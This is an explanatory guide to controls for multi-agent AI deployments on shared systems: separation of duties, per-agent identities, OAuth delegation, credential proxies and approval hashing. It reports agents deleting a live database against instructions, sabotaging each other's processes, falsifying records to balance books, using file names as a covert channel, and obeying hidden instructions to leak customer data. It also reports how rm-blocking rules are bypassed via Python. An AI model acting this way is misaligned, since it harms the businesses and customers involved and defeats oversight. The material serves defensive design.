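# Running several AI agents on shared systems: separate duties, separate identities, rate limits, independent logs and tested rollback

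## Why several agents on shared systems need their own controls

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools so that it can choose and carry out actions over many steps. The model itself only produces text. Surrounding software, called a harness, turns parts of that text into actions on other computer systems and feeds the results back to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans its next step, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. This loop lets an agent try something else when a first attempt fails, but it also lets errors build on each other. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make matters worse with further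 actions based on it.

Each action is a tool call, a short structured message that names an operation and its details, such as "refund, order 4471, £60". The receiving system needs proof that the caller may request this, so the agent presents a credential, a key, password or token that proves an identity or carries a permission. The credential should be tied to a principal, the person, organisation or program on whose authority the agent acts.

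An agent's credentials can let it do things that its principal has not authorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The vendor may be permitted and the amount within the limit, so the payment would go through. An employee would recognise that renewing is a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop, because the renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing would help it process the invoices, and pay, though nobody authorised it to enter into a contract.

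A shared system is a database, code repository, payment service or package server (a store from which programs fetch software components) that several agents use. Agents on a shared system can affect each other even if nobody designed them to work together, and this currently seems to be the usual way they interact. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected agents to one another, except in coding tools that start helper agents for parts of a job. The agents interacted through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

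One example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file store. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a fitting name. Other agents came across the file and took it as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Agents can also use shared systems to exchange messages in ways nobody planned for. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the OpenAI agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 used file names on an internal package server as a message board.

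### A retailer with four kinds of agent

Suppose an online retailer runs four kinds of agent that share one orders database and one payment service. The intake agent reads complaints and writes a summary into the order's record. The refund agent reads the summary and proposes a payment, which the approval agent checks against the order and the refund policy. At night, the reconciliation agent compares the database with the payment service's statement and corrects any mismatches. In busy weeks, the retailer runs several copies of each agent. Each copy counts as a separate agent because it works from its own context, which is the text it has received so far.

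The retailer has tested each of the four agents, and each does its job well, but they could still be unsafe together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier study from the institute where Reid and colleagues work, states that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". It is referring to agents inside a single organisation, with no outsider or rival involved. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that the usual tests would not show whether a group of individually safe agents is safe. In the safety documents that developers publish with new models, Anderson found only two exceptions to single-agent testing: some basic group tests for Claude Opus 5, and a simulated business contest called Vending Bench Arena.

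At least five things can go wrong in the shop that a test of one agent at a time would probably miss.

Agents can approve each other's mistakes. Suppose a customer writes that her parcel never came and asks for £60 back, "as agreed with your manager". The intake agent shortens this to "manager agreed refund". The refund agent proposes £60, and the approval agent approves it because it matches the summary. Both agents relied on the same summary, and nobody checked whether a manager had agreed. Copies of one model make this worse, since they tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their new branch of the code (a separate line of work) the same name. If agents judged complaints as uniformly, a letter that misled the refund agent would probably mislead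 the approval agent too.

Sharing one account among agents creates a different problem. The retailer's agents all log in to the payment service as "shop-bot" because that was quick to set up. When a £900 refund goes out, the service's records show only that "shop-bot" sent it, so the retailer cannot tell which agent paid or which member of staff answers for it. Reid and colleagues name shared credentials as one cause of this failure, which they regard as fixable with existing technology. They are less hopeful about harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. The £60 refund above is close to such a case, because separate names would show which agent did what, but investigators could still argue about which of the three was at fault.

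Agents can overload a shared system without making a mistaken payment. When a payment service slows down, an agent that receives no answer sends its request again. This is sensible for one agent, but fifty agents doing it at once can keep the service down. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and no other means of coordinating. They soon wrote small programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, or roughly one in 20,000. That ratio comes from a single run in an artificial setting, so it means little for a real shop, but the same kind of overload can occur wherever several agents take this approach on a system with limited capacity.

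The fourth failure depends on timing. A customer complains about an £80 order by email and again by chat, and two copies of the refund agent each pick up one message. Each reads "refunded so far: £0" in the database, works out that a £60 refund is less than £80, obtains approval, pays, and writes "refunded so far: £60". The customer now has £120 back on an £80 order, while the database shows £60. Either copy would have been right if it had run alone, and if the second had read the record after the first updated it, it would have found only £20 left to refund. Agents can also overwrite each other's work because their instructions conflict. When Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program into three different languages, without telling them about each other, the agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down each other's processes.

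That night the reconciliation agent finds that the database and the payment statement differ by £60. Its task is to make the books balance, and it can edit both the order records and the shop's own copy of the payment history. It deletes one of the two payments from the copy because that is the quickest way to make the books balance. The books now agree, but the shop has lost its own evidence of the double refund. If the agent's credential also gives access to the retailer's backups, a bad clean-up command can destroy both the data and the backups. A lone agent could do all this too, but when several agents share the systems, the others start work the next morning from the falsified record.

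Each failure has a matching control.

| Failure | Control |
|---|---|
| Agents approve each other's mistakes | Separation of duties divides a sensitive operation so that no single party can complete it alone, and the approver has to check the evidence for itself. |
| Nobody can trace an action | A distinct agent identity gives each agent its own name and credentials, tied to a person who answers for it. |
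| Agents overload a service | Rate limits cap how many actions, or how much money, each agent and the whole group may put through in a given time. |
| Agents overwrite each other's changes | Conflict tests run the agents' actions in overlapping orders before release, and a rehearsed rollback returns the data to an earlier valid state when a conflict still gets through. |
| A failing agent changes records or backups | Independent logs and backups sit on a system that no agent's credential can alter. |

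Banks and accounting departments have long had one person request a payment and another approve it, and Reid and colleagues think that organisations can extend much of this practice to agents. They also list ways in which agents differ from staff. Agents act faster than a supervisor can step in, every copy can have the same flaw, and the threat of dismissal does not deter them.

### Instructions and enforced limits

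The retailer can't enforce the five controls by writing them into the agents' prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this approach "Pretty Please" enforcement. The model processes an instruction such as "Never refund more than £100 without approval" along with the complaint, the order and everything else in its input. The instruction may well make a forbidden refund less likely, but nothing stops the refund if the model produces the tool call anyway.

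Software outside the model can enforce the limit instead. For example, the payment service can refuse any refund above £100 that a second identity has not approved, whatever text the model has produced. Limits can also be enforced by a policy gate, a separate program between the agent and the system that allows, refuses or escalates each action the agent proposes.

A rule written in a prompt can fail even when no one is attacking the model. Attackers do get models to ignore their rules, for instance by hiding instructions in a complaint, but Baracaldo lists several other causes. Models do not follow their standing instructions reliably. A harmless error, such as a missing file, can lead an agent to explore a system without authorisation. Training can also leave a model inclined to finish the task by any available route. Baracaldo gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a company's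 live production database after clear instructions to change nothing. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, concludes that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism", after tests in which three models with a written approval rule let through 78.1% of dangerous operations.

Software limits have gaps of their own, which depend on where the limits are enforced. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, states that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules. One such rule blocks every command that starts with "rm", the usual instruction for deleting files. Jing lists file operations through another programming language, such as Python, among the standard ways around rules that match text. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code describes a sandbox, a restricted area enforced by the core of the operating system. It applies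 to a command and everything the command starts, so switching to Python does not get around it. The sandbox does not cover the agent's built-in tool for reading files, so the retailer would still need a permission rule for that tool.

Some rules also can't be turned into hard limits. A program can compare £140 with £100, but it can't easily decide whether a reply to an angry customer is fair, or whether renewing a subscription is part of processing invoices. For vague rules such as fairness, Baracaldo accepts that imperfect, model-based checks are the best available and sees nothing wrong with using prompts as guidance, but objects to using a prompt where a hard limit was available. For the renewal, OpenAI's answer is to send any new commitment to an independent approver instead of letting the agent decide.

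When the retailer estimates how much damage an agent could do, it should count only enforced limits and leave out instructions in the prompt, because nothing enforces them. Security engineers use the term blast radius for the harm an agent can still cause after all enforced limits apply. OpenAI distinguishes this from the agent's reach, which is everything it can read, change or contact. If the refund agent's credential opens an account holding £50,000, the whole account is within its reach. But if the payment service refuses unapproved refunds above £100 and accepts at most 40 refunds an hour from one agent, a faulty agent can pay out at most £4,000 an hour without approval, or £8,000 if staff take two hours to notice.

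The sum is also wrong for a group of agents. Ten copies with the same fault, each within its own limit, could pay out £80,000 in those two hours, which is more than the account holds. A per-agent limit is therefore a poor guide to their combined blast radius. Agents can also cause harm that isn't financial. If an agent has read customers' addresses, a later approval step can block the message it tries to send but can't undo the access.

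### Four kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether the five controls work in practice. Theory and technical specifications are the most exact. They can show what a control guarantees and why, but only under certain assumptions. Someone has to check those assumptions on the actual machines, for example that no agent can write to the log.

Controlled experiments come closer to showing cause and effect, but in narrow settings. Jing ran 313 test cases through eight versions of a system. In each of two pairs of neighbouring versions, only one mechanism differed, so that mechanism is the likely explanation for any change in results. Jing did not study collusion between agents. Anthropic's experiments did involve groups of agents, but Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to behave less uniformly than the ones it tested.

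Case reports describe losses on real systems, including failures that no experimenter had thought to test. They lack a comparison, because nobody can rerun the incident with a rate limit in place. The company whose system failed often provides the account, and people seldom write a report when a control works. Surveys cover far more organisations and can give an idea of how many claim to use a control. However, they depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit, and a manager who reports that agents have separate identities may never have looked at the login records.

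## Separation of duties and why one agent's approval of another can fail

Separation of duties came into computing from bookkeeping. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) gives the example of a company that pays by cheque. One clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it and a different clerk issues the cheque, so a fraud would need all three to collude. An honest mistake gets through without any collusion if the supervisor shares the clerk's misunderstanding. Shared misunderstandings are also the main weakness when one agent approves another's work.

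### The static and the dynamic rule

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends separation of privilege, which means that, where feasible, a lock should need two keys, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. If the retailer's refund agent and approval agent both log in as "shop-bot", anyone who controls that account holds both keys.

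Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper on commercial integrity dealt with business records, where falsified accounts are often a bigger worry than leaked secrets. In their scheme, staff can change the accounts only by running programs that someone has certified to keep the books consistent. A list specifies who may run which program on which records, and a security officer must certify that it keeps conflicting duties apart.

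Separation of duties is now a standard control, listed as AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST. AC-5 requires an organisation to document which duties need separating and to set access permissions accordingly. The people who administer access should not also administer the audit records.

Many systems implement this through role-based access control, which assigns permissions to roles and roles to users. The static rule is that no identity may hold two conflicting roles. More generally, an administrator names a set of roles and a number n, and no identity may hold n or more roles from the set. For the retailer, the set could be "propose refund" and "approve refund", with n = 2. If the set also included "send payment" and n were 3, one agent could still hold both refund roles and approve a refund it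 had proposed.

Under the dynamic rule, no identity may play two conflicting roles on the same transaction. In Sandhu's example, a clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others. A supervisor may stand in for an absent clerk, but someone else must then approve that voucher. Sandhu enforces the rule by giving each voucher its own record, which starts as a list of steps and the role each requires. The system fills in a name as each person acts. If Tom prepared the voucher and Dick approved it, the system rejects Tom when he tries to issue the cheque.

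According to Sandhu, Clark and Wilson thought the dynamic rule was too difficult to be more than optional. Sandhu disagreed, and Nash and Poland described a dynamic policy from real commerce that could run efficiently, but Crampton (2003) expected the few existing models for enforcing separation to scale poorly. In some role-based systems, "dynamic" refers to a weaker rule that only stops a user from activating both roles in one login session. Under that rule, an agent could propose a refund, log out, log back in under the other role and approve it, so the retailer should check the refund's history instead.

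Both rules assume that a second identity brings a second judgement, which is usually true of people. But if the retailer has an agent that is allowed to both propose and approve refunds, the retailer can start two copies, have one propose a refund and the other approve it, and comply fully with the dynamic rule. Jing quotes an industry analysis which notes that humans cannot approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other."

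### How modest permissions combine

Suppose the intake agent may update customers' details, because people move house and change banks. A stranger emails in a customer's name, reports a missing parcel and gives a new bank account. The intake agent updates the account, the refund agent proposes £60, and the approval agent confirms that the order exists and the amount is within policy, so the stranger gets the money. Every agent stays within its permissions, but nobody has authorised refunds to a bank account supplied by email.

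Sandhu similarly argued that a supervisor who creates an account should not approve cheques for it, even though the account and the cheque are separate records. NIST also notes that separation-of-duties violations can span several systems, and tells organisations to consider all the systems together.

The retailer can look for such combinations by listing the permissions required for a sensitive operation, here a refund to a new bank account, and marking which agents have each one.

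| Agent | Change the account | Propose a refund | Record an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Yes | No | No |
| Refund | No | Yes | No |
| Approval | No | No | Yes |
| Reconciliation | Yes | No | Yes, if the orders database holds the approvals |

A set of agents can complete the operation if, for every column, at least one of them has a "yes". The retailer expected this to require the intake, refund and approval agents, but the refund and reconciliation agents can do it together without the others. The reconciliation agent is allowed to edit every field of an order, including the one that records approval. Nobody meant to let it approve refunds, but its permission to correct records allows it to.

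If the retailer moves approvals to a store where only the approval agent can write, every remaining set includes the approval agent. This still doesn't stop the stranger, because the approval agent never checks where the money goes. The retailer could add a fourth requirement, confirmation of any new account, which only a member of staff can give.

The table also has to include indirect powers. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that determining whether someone can read a file also requires checking whether that person can change the file's permissions, or change who may change them. The retailer should also check whether an agent can start helpers with their own permissions, or write text that another agent will treat as fact.

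Four kinds of agent form only 15 possible sets, but 20 kinds form more than a million. The retailer can start with single agents and pairs, which number 210 for 20 kinds. For each set that can complete the operation, it should then check whether one message, one fault or one person could drive all the members, in which case the set amounts to a single party.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the refund agent gets 2% of cases wrong and the approval agent misses 10% of errors. Out of 10,000 proposed refunds, 200 are wrong. If the two agents' failures are independent, the approval agent lets 20 of these through, which is 0.2% of all cases.

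Now suppose half of the 200 errors come from a blind spot that both agents share, such as taking "manager agreed refund" as proof that a manager agreed. The approval agent misses all 100 of these and 10 of the other 100. That leaves 110 wrong refunds, or 1.1%, which is five and a half times as many. If e is the refund agent's error rate, m the approver's miss rate on ordinary errors and s the share of errors from the common blind spot, then:

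remaining errors = e × (s + (1 − s) × m)

The figure of one half is illustrative, and the real share could be much lower or higher. But the formula gives some idea of which improvements are worth making. If the retailer halves the miss rate on ordinary errors to 5%, 1.05% of cases still go wrong. A second approval agent with the same blind spot brings this to 1.01% at best. If the retailer instead uses an approver that shares the blind spot on only a quarter of the errors, 0.65% of cases go wrong, even though this approver is no better at catching ordinary errors.

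Tests can easily miss a shared blind spot. If the retailer plants ordinary errors, such as wrong amounts, the approval agent catches 90% of them, so its miss rate appears to be 10%. But it misses 110 of the refund agent's own 200 errors, or 55%. To detect this, staff would have to investigate a random sample of approved refunds from the original evidence. In a sample of 1,000, they should find about 11 wrong refunds if half the errors are shared, and about 2 if the failures are independent. The calculation leaves out any influence the agents have on each other, such as one agent copying another's rule-breaking.

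### What makes reviewers differ

NIST strictly defines independence for a related problem, inspecting files that pass between networks with different security levels. Independent filters must use different code and supporting libraries, and run as separate processes. Two copies of one model would fail this test. Models from two companies come closer, but they may have been trained on much of the same text, so the retailer shouldn't treat their errors as independent without checking.

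Giving the approval agent different information may well matter more than giving it a different model. If it sees only "manager agreed refund", changing its model probably won't help much. If it can read the courier's delivery record and the manager's messages, it might notice that nobody had agreed to the refund, even if it runs the same model as the refund agent.

However, reading the original complaint exposes the approval agent to any instructions hidden in it. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a partial solution for the system of that name, which they built at Amazon to run groups of agents. A helper agent without permissions reads the untrusted text and answers one question. A program passes on only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and turns any other reply into "unclear". A planted instruction can still produce a wrong answer, but it can't reach the agent that acts.

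Shared incentives can also make two reviewers fail together. An employee whose bonus depends on closing complaints quickly is a poor check on a colleague with the same bonus. Similarly, if two agents' prompts both stress speed, both agents may lean towards paying refunds. The retailer can instead tell the approval agent to look for reasons to refuse, and judge it on both the bad refunds it catches and the valid ones it wrongly blocks.

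A fixed rule differs from a model more reliably than a second model does. A program can add up all refunds on an order and refuse a total above the purchase price, however persuasive the customer's letter is. It will miss whatever its programmer left out, but those gaps are unlikely to match the model's. A human reviewer has the added advantage of being able to call the manager and ask, but loses much of it by reading only the agents' summary.

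Duties also need to be separated among the people who build the agents. Sandhu wants three separate programs to prepare, approve and issue a cheque, with no single programmer able to modify all of them. Sandhu rejects the argument that, once programs make the decisions, one program can do all three steps provided its programmer doesn't use it. By the same reasoning, an employee who can edit the prompts of both the refund agent and the approval agent effectively holds both duties.

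### Approving exact content, once

Even a careful approval fails if the payment differs from what the approver saw. The refund agent could obtain approval for £60 and then submit £600, or submit the approved £60 twice. The retailer can prevent both by tying each approval to its exact content and accepting it only once:

1. The refund agent submits the order number, amount, destination and reason. The policy gate stores this text and computes its hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever the text does.
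2. The approval agent reads the stored text and approves that hash under its own identity.
3. The payment service computes the hash again from the request it is about to carry out. It pays only if the hashes match, the proposer and approver are different, and the approval is unused.
4. The payment service marks the approval as used in the same step in which it accepts the payment.

Jing fixed two gaps that tests exposed in earlier versions of the system. An early version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run something else. A later version accepted some approvals a second time. In the final design, the program that executes the action also records that it has used the approval, so the approval can't work again even if a later bookkeeping step fails.

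A matching hash proves that the content hasn't changed since the approval, but not that the reason is true or that the situation is still the same. If the approval agent relied on "refunded so far: £0", that line should be part of the approved text, and the payment service should check it again before paying.

### Writer, approver and executor in L3M

L3M separates these duties when building software, where text that an agent wrote becomes a running program. One party writes, another approves and a third executes. In the simplest case, an agent edits a Makefile, which is a file of build commands. Only a human can approve it, using a command that stores a hash of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. No agent can write to where the hash is stored. The executor runs the Makefile only while its content is unchanged, and the model can't add anything to the commands.

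This approval is tied to exact content, but it stays valid until someone edits the file. That seems reasonable for a build that people repeat all day. A refund approval that worked this way would allow the same payment repeatedly.

Eisenach and colleagues also describe a build with two agents. The builder downloads public components, then compiles the private source code with the network switched off, but it may not run the result. A parent agent passes the finished program, identified by its hash, to a runner, which can execute the program but not alter it. If a planted instruction takes over the builder, the resulting program can't run until the parent passes it on. The parent still has to examine the program, since a malicious program would also match its hash. Compiling can also execute code, so the build needs its own sandbox.

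Another of their designs separates reading private data from sending data out. A private agent can read the source code but has no network access, and it mails questions to a researcher agent that can search the web but can't see the code. If the private agent's mail has a fixed total length of k bytes, it can reveal at most 8k bits about the code (1,600 bits for 200 bytes), however much the researcher sends. The limit holds only if the agents have no other channel, such as shared files or the timing of the mail, and L3M does not yet enforce it.

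L3M's designers wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved, for example, that no agent can grant permissions to itself and that a new helper's permissions never exceed its parent's. These proofs cover individual checks. The designers argue that the checks work together, but they have not fully proved it. Some of the splits are optional. If a person gives one agent both the private code and open network access, L3M allows it, so someone still has to look for dangerous combinations.

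### Slow approvals and extra parts to attack

One objection is that human approval becomes either a bottleneck or a formality. If the retailer handles 10,000 refunds a week and a person spends two minutes on each, review takes 333 hours a week, or about nine full-time employees. Staff under that pressure may start approving by habit.

The usual reply is to send people only the cases that need them. In L3M, most actions that the system can undo, or whose reach a person has limited beforehand, go ahead without review. A reviewer model judges the rest, and the agent can accept the verdict, switch to a safer method, withdraw its proposal or defend it. A human decides only if the agent and reviewer still disagree after a further round. Eisenach and colleagues tried this on 37 command-line tasks, reviewing only shell commands, which made up about a quarter of all tool calls. A human would have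 had to settle a disagreement on 2.4% of the reviewed calls. Success rates barely changed, but each attempt needed about 85% more model calls.

That is encouraging for workload, but the quality of the reviews is less clear. The reviewer initially objected to about a third of the calls, but about nine in ten of the second rounds ended with a "safe" verdict. Most of the objections may have been false alarms, or the reviewer may have been too easily persuaded, and the published figures don't show which. No human took part, because the researchers had decided in advance how any remaining disagreement would be resolved.

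The retailer could have staff review only refunds above £100 and refunds to new accounts. If these make up 5% of the total, review takes about 17 hours a week. The dynamic rule also helps, because any available employee can approve a refund that someone else proposed. Sandhu warned that without such flexibility, people would try to get around the controls to do their jobs.

Staff may not read requests carefully even when there are fewer of them. The retailer can test this by planting refund requests it knows are wrong and counting how many the staff catch. If an approver says yes to everything, m is 100% and the formula above gives the original 2%.

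Another objection is that each additional agent gives attackers another target. Saltzer and Schroeder's principles partly support this, since they also include keeping protection mechanisms as small and simple as possible. Whether a split helps depends on what an attacker can do with one captured agent. Suppose a malicious letter has a 5% chance of taking over any agent that reads it. If one agent can both propose and approve refunds, the attacker gets a refund 5% of the time. If the attack must succeed on two agents independently, this falls to 0.25%, but the chance of capturing at least one of them rises to 9.75%. Splitting the work therefore increases the risk of any harm that either agent can do alone, such as leaking addresses that both can read. And if both agents run the same model and read the same letter, the chance of a fraudulent refund may stay close to 5%.

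The approver should hold as few permissions as possible. L3M's reviewer has no tools, and the system ignores any tool calls in the reviewer's reply. An attacker who controls the reviewer can obtain a false "safe" verdict but can't use the reviewer to take actions. L3M also counts a missing verdict as an objection, so disabling the reviewer doesn't get an action approved unless the operator has chosen to approve unresolved cases automatically.

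## Separate identities and delegated authority

A payment service can check that different agents proposed and approved a refund only if it can tell them apart. The retailer's payment service can't tell its agents apart, because they all log in as "shop-bot". If a copy of the refund agent starts making bad payments, staff can't shut out that copy alone, because changing the "shop-bot" password locks out every agent. They may then give the new password to the faulty copy, since the records don't show which copy was at fault. OpenAI's agents similarly shared a credential for a package server in 2026.

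The retailer could instead let each agent use the login of the employee who started it. Suppose Dana, who works in customer service, shares her login with a refund agent. The records name Dana whether she or the agent made a payment, the agent can open her email, and the retailer can't block the agent without blocking her too. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on public comments about agent identity, describes this sharing as already common. Sharing causes the most trouble where an organisation must be able to prove who did something, as with payments. Agents installed on an employee's computer often run under that person's account, causing the same problems.

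### A separate name and separate permissions

*AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that people often treat separate identities and separate permissions as the same thing. An agent has a separate identity if it acts under a name that no human uses, and separate permissions if it has only those its own task requires and inherits none from a person.

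The retailer could give its agents separate identities without limiting their authority, or the reverse. If each agent has its own name but all are administrators, the records will show which agent took each action, but any of them could still empty the retailer's account. If the agents keep sharing "shop-bot" and it can only issue refunds below £100, losses will be smaller, but nobody will be able to trace them to a particular agent. Ten copies of the refund agent need ten names, though they can all have the same permissions.

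AWS recommends giving each kind of agent its own role and setting an organisation-wide rule that bars agents from taking on roles meant for humans. Without that rule, an agent with its own identity and few permissions may still be able to switch to a more powerful human role.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose Dana asks a refund agent to pay back £60 on order 4471.

1. **The agent's program proves what it is.** Engineers call a running program a workload. When the refund agent starts, an identity service checks facts about it, such as which machine it runs on and which software it contains. If these match the retailer's records, the service issues a short-lived credential in the name "refund-agent-7". The credential is tied to a private key, which the program uses to prove that the name is its own. SPIFFE, an open standard for naming workloads, works this way, and cloud providers have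 their own versions.
2. **A token service names both parties.** Dana logs in to the token service and agrees that the agent may act for her, so the agent never sees her password. The agent then sends the token service one token that represents Dana and another that represents itself, and receives a new token for this refund.
3. **The payment service checks the new token.** It pays only if the token is valid and matches the request.

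The second step uses OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to someone's data or accounts. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, define how a program swaps one token for another. The new token could contain these fields:

| Field | Content | What the payment service checks |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The retailer's token service | The issuer is trusted and its signature is valid. |
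| sub (subject) | Dana | Dana may make this refund. |
| act (actor) | refund-agent-7 | The agent may make it too. |
| aud (audience) | Payment service | The token is meant for this service. |
| scope | Create a refund | The request is for this type of operation. |
| exp (expiry) | 10:05 | The token is still valid. |
| Task details | Order 4471, £60 | The order and amount match the request. |

The "act" field makes this delegation, in which the agent acts for Dana but keeps its own identity. Jones and colleagues contrast it with impersonation, in which the payment service receives only Dana's identity. The agent's own token is optional in the request, but if the programmer leaves it out, the new token can only be used for impersonation.

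The retailer added the task details itself. The scope limits the token to refunds but not to a particular refund, so a thief who found the token in a log file could use it to pay out a different amount. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends transaction tokens for requests that pass between the parts of a service. Each is tied to one transaction, so a thief can't use it with a changed amount. The payment service still has to check the approval agent's decision separately, even when the token is valid.

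Systems differ in where they record the user and the agent. Kasselman and colleagues put the user in "sub" and the agent in "client_id". One method that AWS describes puts the agent in "sub" and the user in a custom field, "onBehalfOf". A payment service built for the first format could mistake the agent for the employee if it received the second. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format in which "client_id" identifies the registered application and "act" identifies the party that is acting. That would help the retailer if it registers the refund agent once and runs ten copies of it.

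### Only what both may do

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, gives the rule that an agent acting for a person may do only what both are allowed to do. If Dana may refund up to £200 on British orders, and the refund agent may refund up to £100 on any order, then the agent may refund up to £100 on British orders when acting for Dana. It can't refund £150 on a British order for her, although she could do so herself, or £50 on a French order, although it could for a colleague who handles France.

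An agent that works for the business as a whole, such as the reconciliation agent, has no user whose permissions could limit it. Thakker would run it only under its own identity, with permissions tailored to its job.

The same rule applies to chains of agents. At each step, the recipient may take an action only if the giver could take it, the giver passed on the authority to take it, and the recipient's own limit allows it. Suppose the refund agent hands the payment to a payment helper, which uses a transfer helper for bank transfers. Dana starts with a limit of £200, and every step concerns order 4471.

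| Delegation | Giver's limit | Amount passed on | Recipient's own limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana to refund agent | £200 | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| Refund agent to payment helper | £100 | £60 | £500 | £60 |
| Payment helper to transfer helper | £60 | £80 | £500 | £60 |

In the last step, the payment helper tries to pass on more authority than it has, perhaps because a planted instruction misled it. The result is still £60, the smallest of the three amounts. A stricter token service would refuse the request altogether and alert someone.

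The token exchange standard doesn't guarantee this. Each new token can list the earlier agents in its "act" field, but Jones and colleagues say that a service must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. If the token service mistakenly issued a token for £80, the payment service would check that amount against Dana's £200 limit and the transfer helper's £500 limit, and would pay. The £60 limit holds only if the token service writes it into the token. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting the scope but don't require it, so the retailer has to set this rule itself and test it.

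Delegation chains that cross company boundaries are harder to manage because no single token service handles every step. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) argues that existing tokens were designed for a few steps within one organisation and don't adequately limit authority that agents pass on repeatedly.

Even if authority never increases as agents delegate it, they can still be allowed to spend too much in total, as with separate limits for each agent. If the refund agent authorises ten payment helpers to pay out £60 each, together they can pay out £600, so the payment service also needs to keep a running total for the order.

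### The confused deputy

Programs often hold permissions that their users lack, and a user may get a program to misuse those permissions. Norm Hardy described the classic case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected folder that also contained the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

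The payment helper could make the same mistake. The intake agent has no right to make refunds, but if it can message the payment helper, and the helper pays whenever its own £500 limit allows, the intake agent can effectively make refunds too. Hardy's solution was to have each request carry the permission it needs. The compiler would then have used the user's permission for the user's file and its own for the statistics. A delegated token can work similarly. If the helper must present a token based on the intake agent's authority, the payment service refuses the refund because that authority doesn't cover refunds.

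This doesn't help when everyone in the chain does have the authority. Suppose a customer falsely claims that order 4471 never arrived, and the refund agent accepts the claim. Dana and the agent are both allowed to refund this order, so the token is valid and the payment goes through. The identity check also doesn't detect when instructions in a letter have taken over the agent, because the same program is still running on the same machine. Thakker describes a support agent that follows hidden instructions in a ticket and leaks customer records a few at a time in its replies to the attacker. The agent reads its usual data and uses systems it is allowed to use. A separate identity would help investigators tie the leak to one agent, but it wouldn't stop the leak.

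### Who holds the secret

An agent that holds its own password or key can leak it, for example by copying it into a reply. Kasselman and colleagues therefore say that the language model must never have access to credentials. The harness can keep credentials out of the model's input, but an agent that can run commands on the same machine may still find them.

A credential proxy is a separate program that adds the credential to a request after the agent has sent it. Thakker points out that whether the agent holds the credential and how long the credential stays valid are separate choices. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use the credential, while a proxy keeps it away from the agent. In the strongest setup, the proxy verifies which agent is calling, obtains a short-lived credential for that one call and attaches it to the request.

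The proxy can also hide the agents' separate identities from the services behind it. Suppose refund-agent-7 and refund-agent-8 each prove their identity to the proxy, which then sends both requests to the payment service with a single "shop-bot" key. The two agents look identical in the payment service's records, and cancelling the key cuts off both. The retailer should use a separate key for each agent if the payment service allows it. If not, the retailer has to rely on the proxy's records to tell the agents apart, and the proxy has to be able to block one agent while still serving the others.

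Thakker told Help Net Security about other problems with proxies. A proxy that attaches credentials to any request is itself a confused deputy, so it should first check the destination and the agent's permissions. A proxy that passes the caller's own token to the next service creates another place where the token can be stolen. Putting a vault on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret to another place on that machine.

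### Names for agents that live for seconds

*Assembly Required*, an article from the identity professionals' association IDPro, notes that most copies of agents run for only seconds or minutes. Staff can't register each one by hand, so the identity service has to name them automatically when they start.

At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, Karthik Rampalli argued that when a helper uses its parent's credential, the receiving service treats every request as the parent's. According to the IETF notes, one participant asked how a helper could share a credential that requires proof of a private key. The objection is fair, since a stolen or copied version of such a token is useless without the key. But if the parent signs requests on the helper's behalf, the records will still name only the parent.

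The retailer can give each helper its own name and record which agent started it. On AWS, a parent agent can take on a helper's role before starting the helper, and the guidance is to put the parent's name in the session name. The retailer also shouldn't reuse names, because if "refund-helper-3" was one agent on Monday and another on Tuesday, an investigator could easily blame the wrong one. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from an Anthropic employee, gives each agent an identifier that nobody can reassign.

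### Stopping an agent and cancelling its tokens

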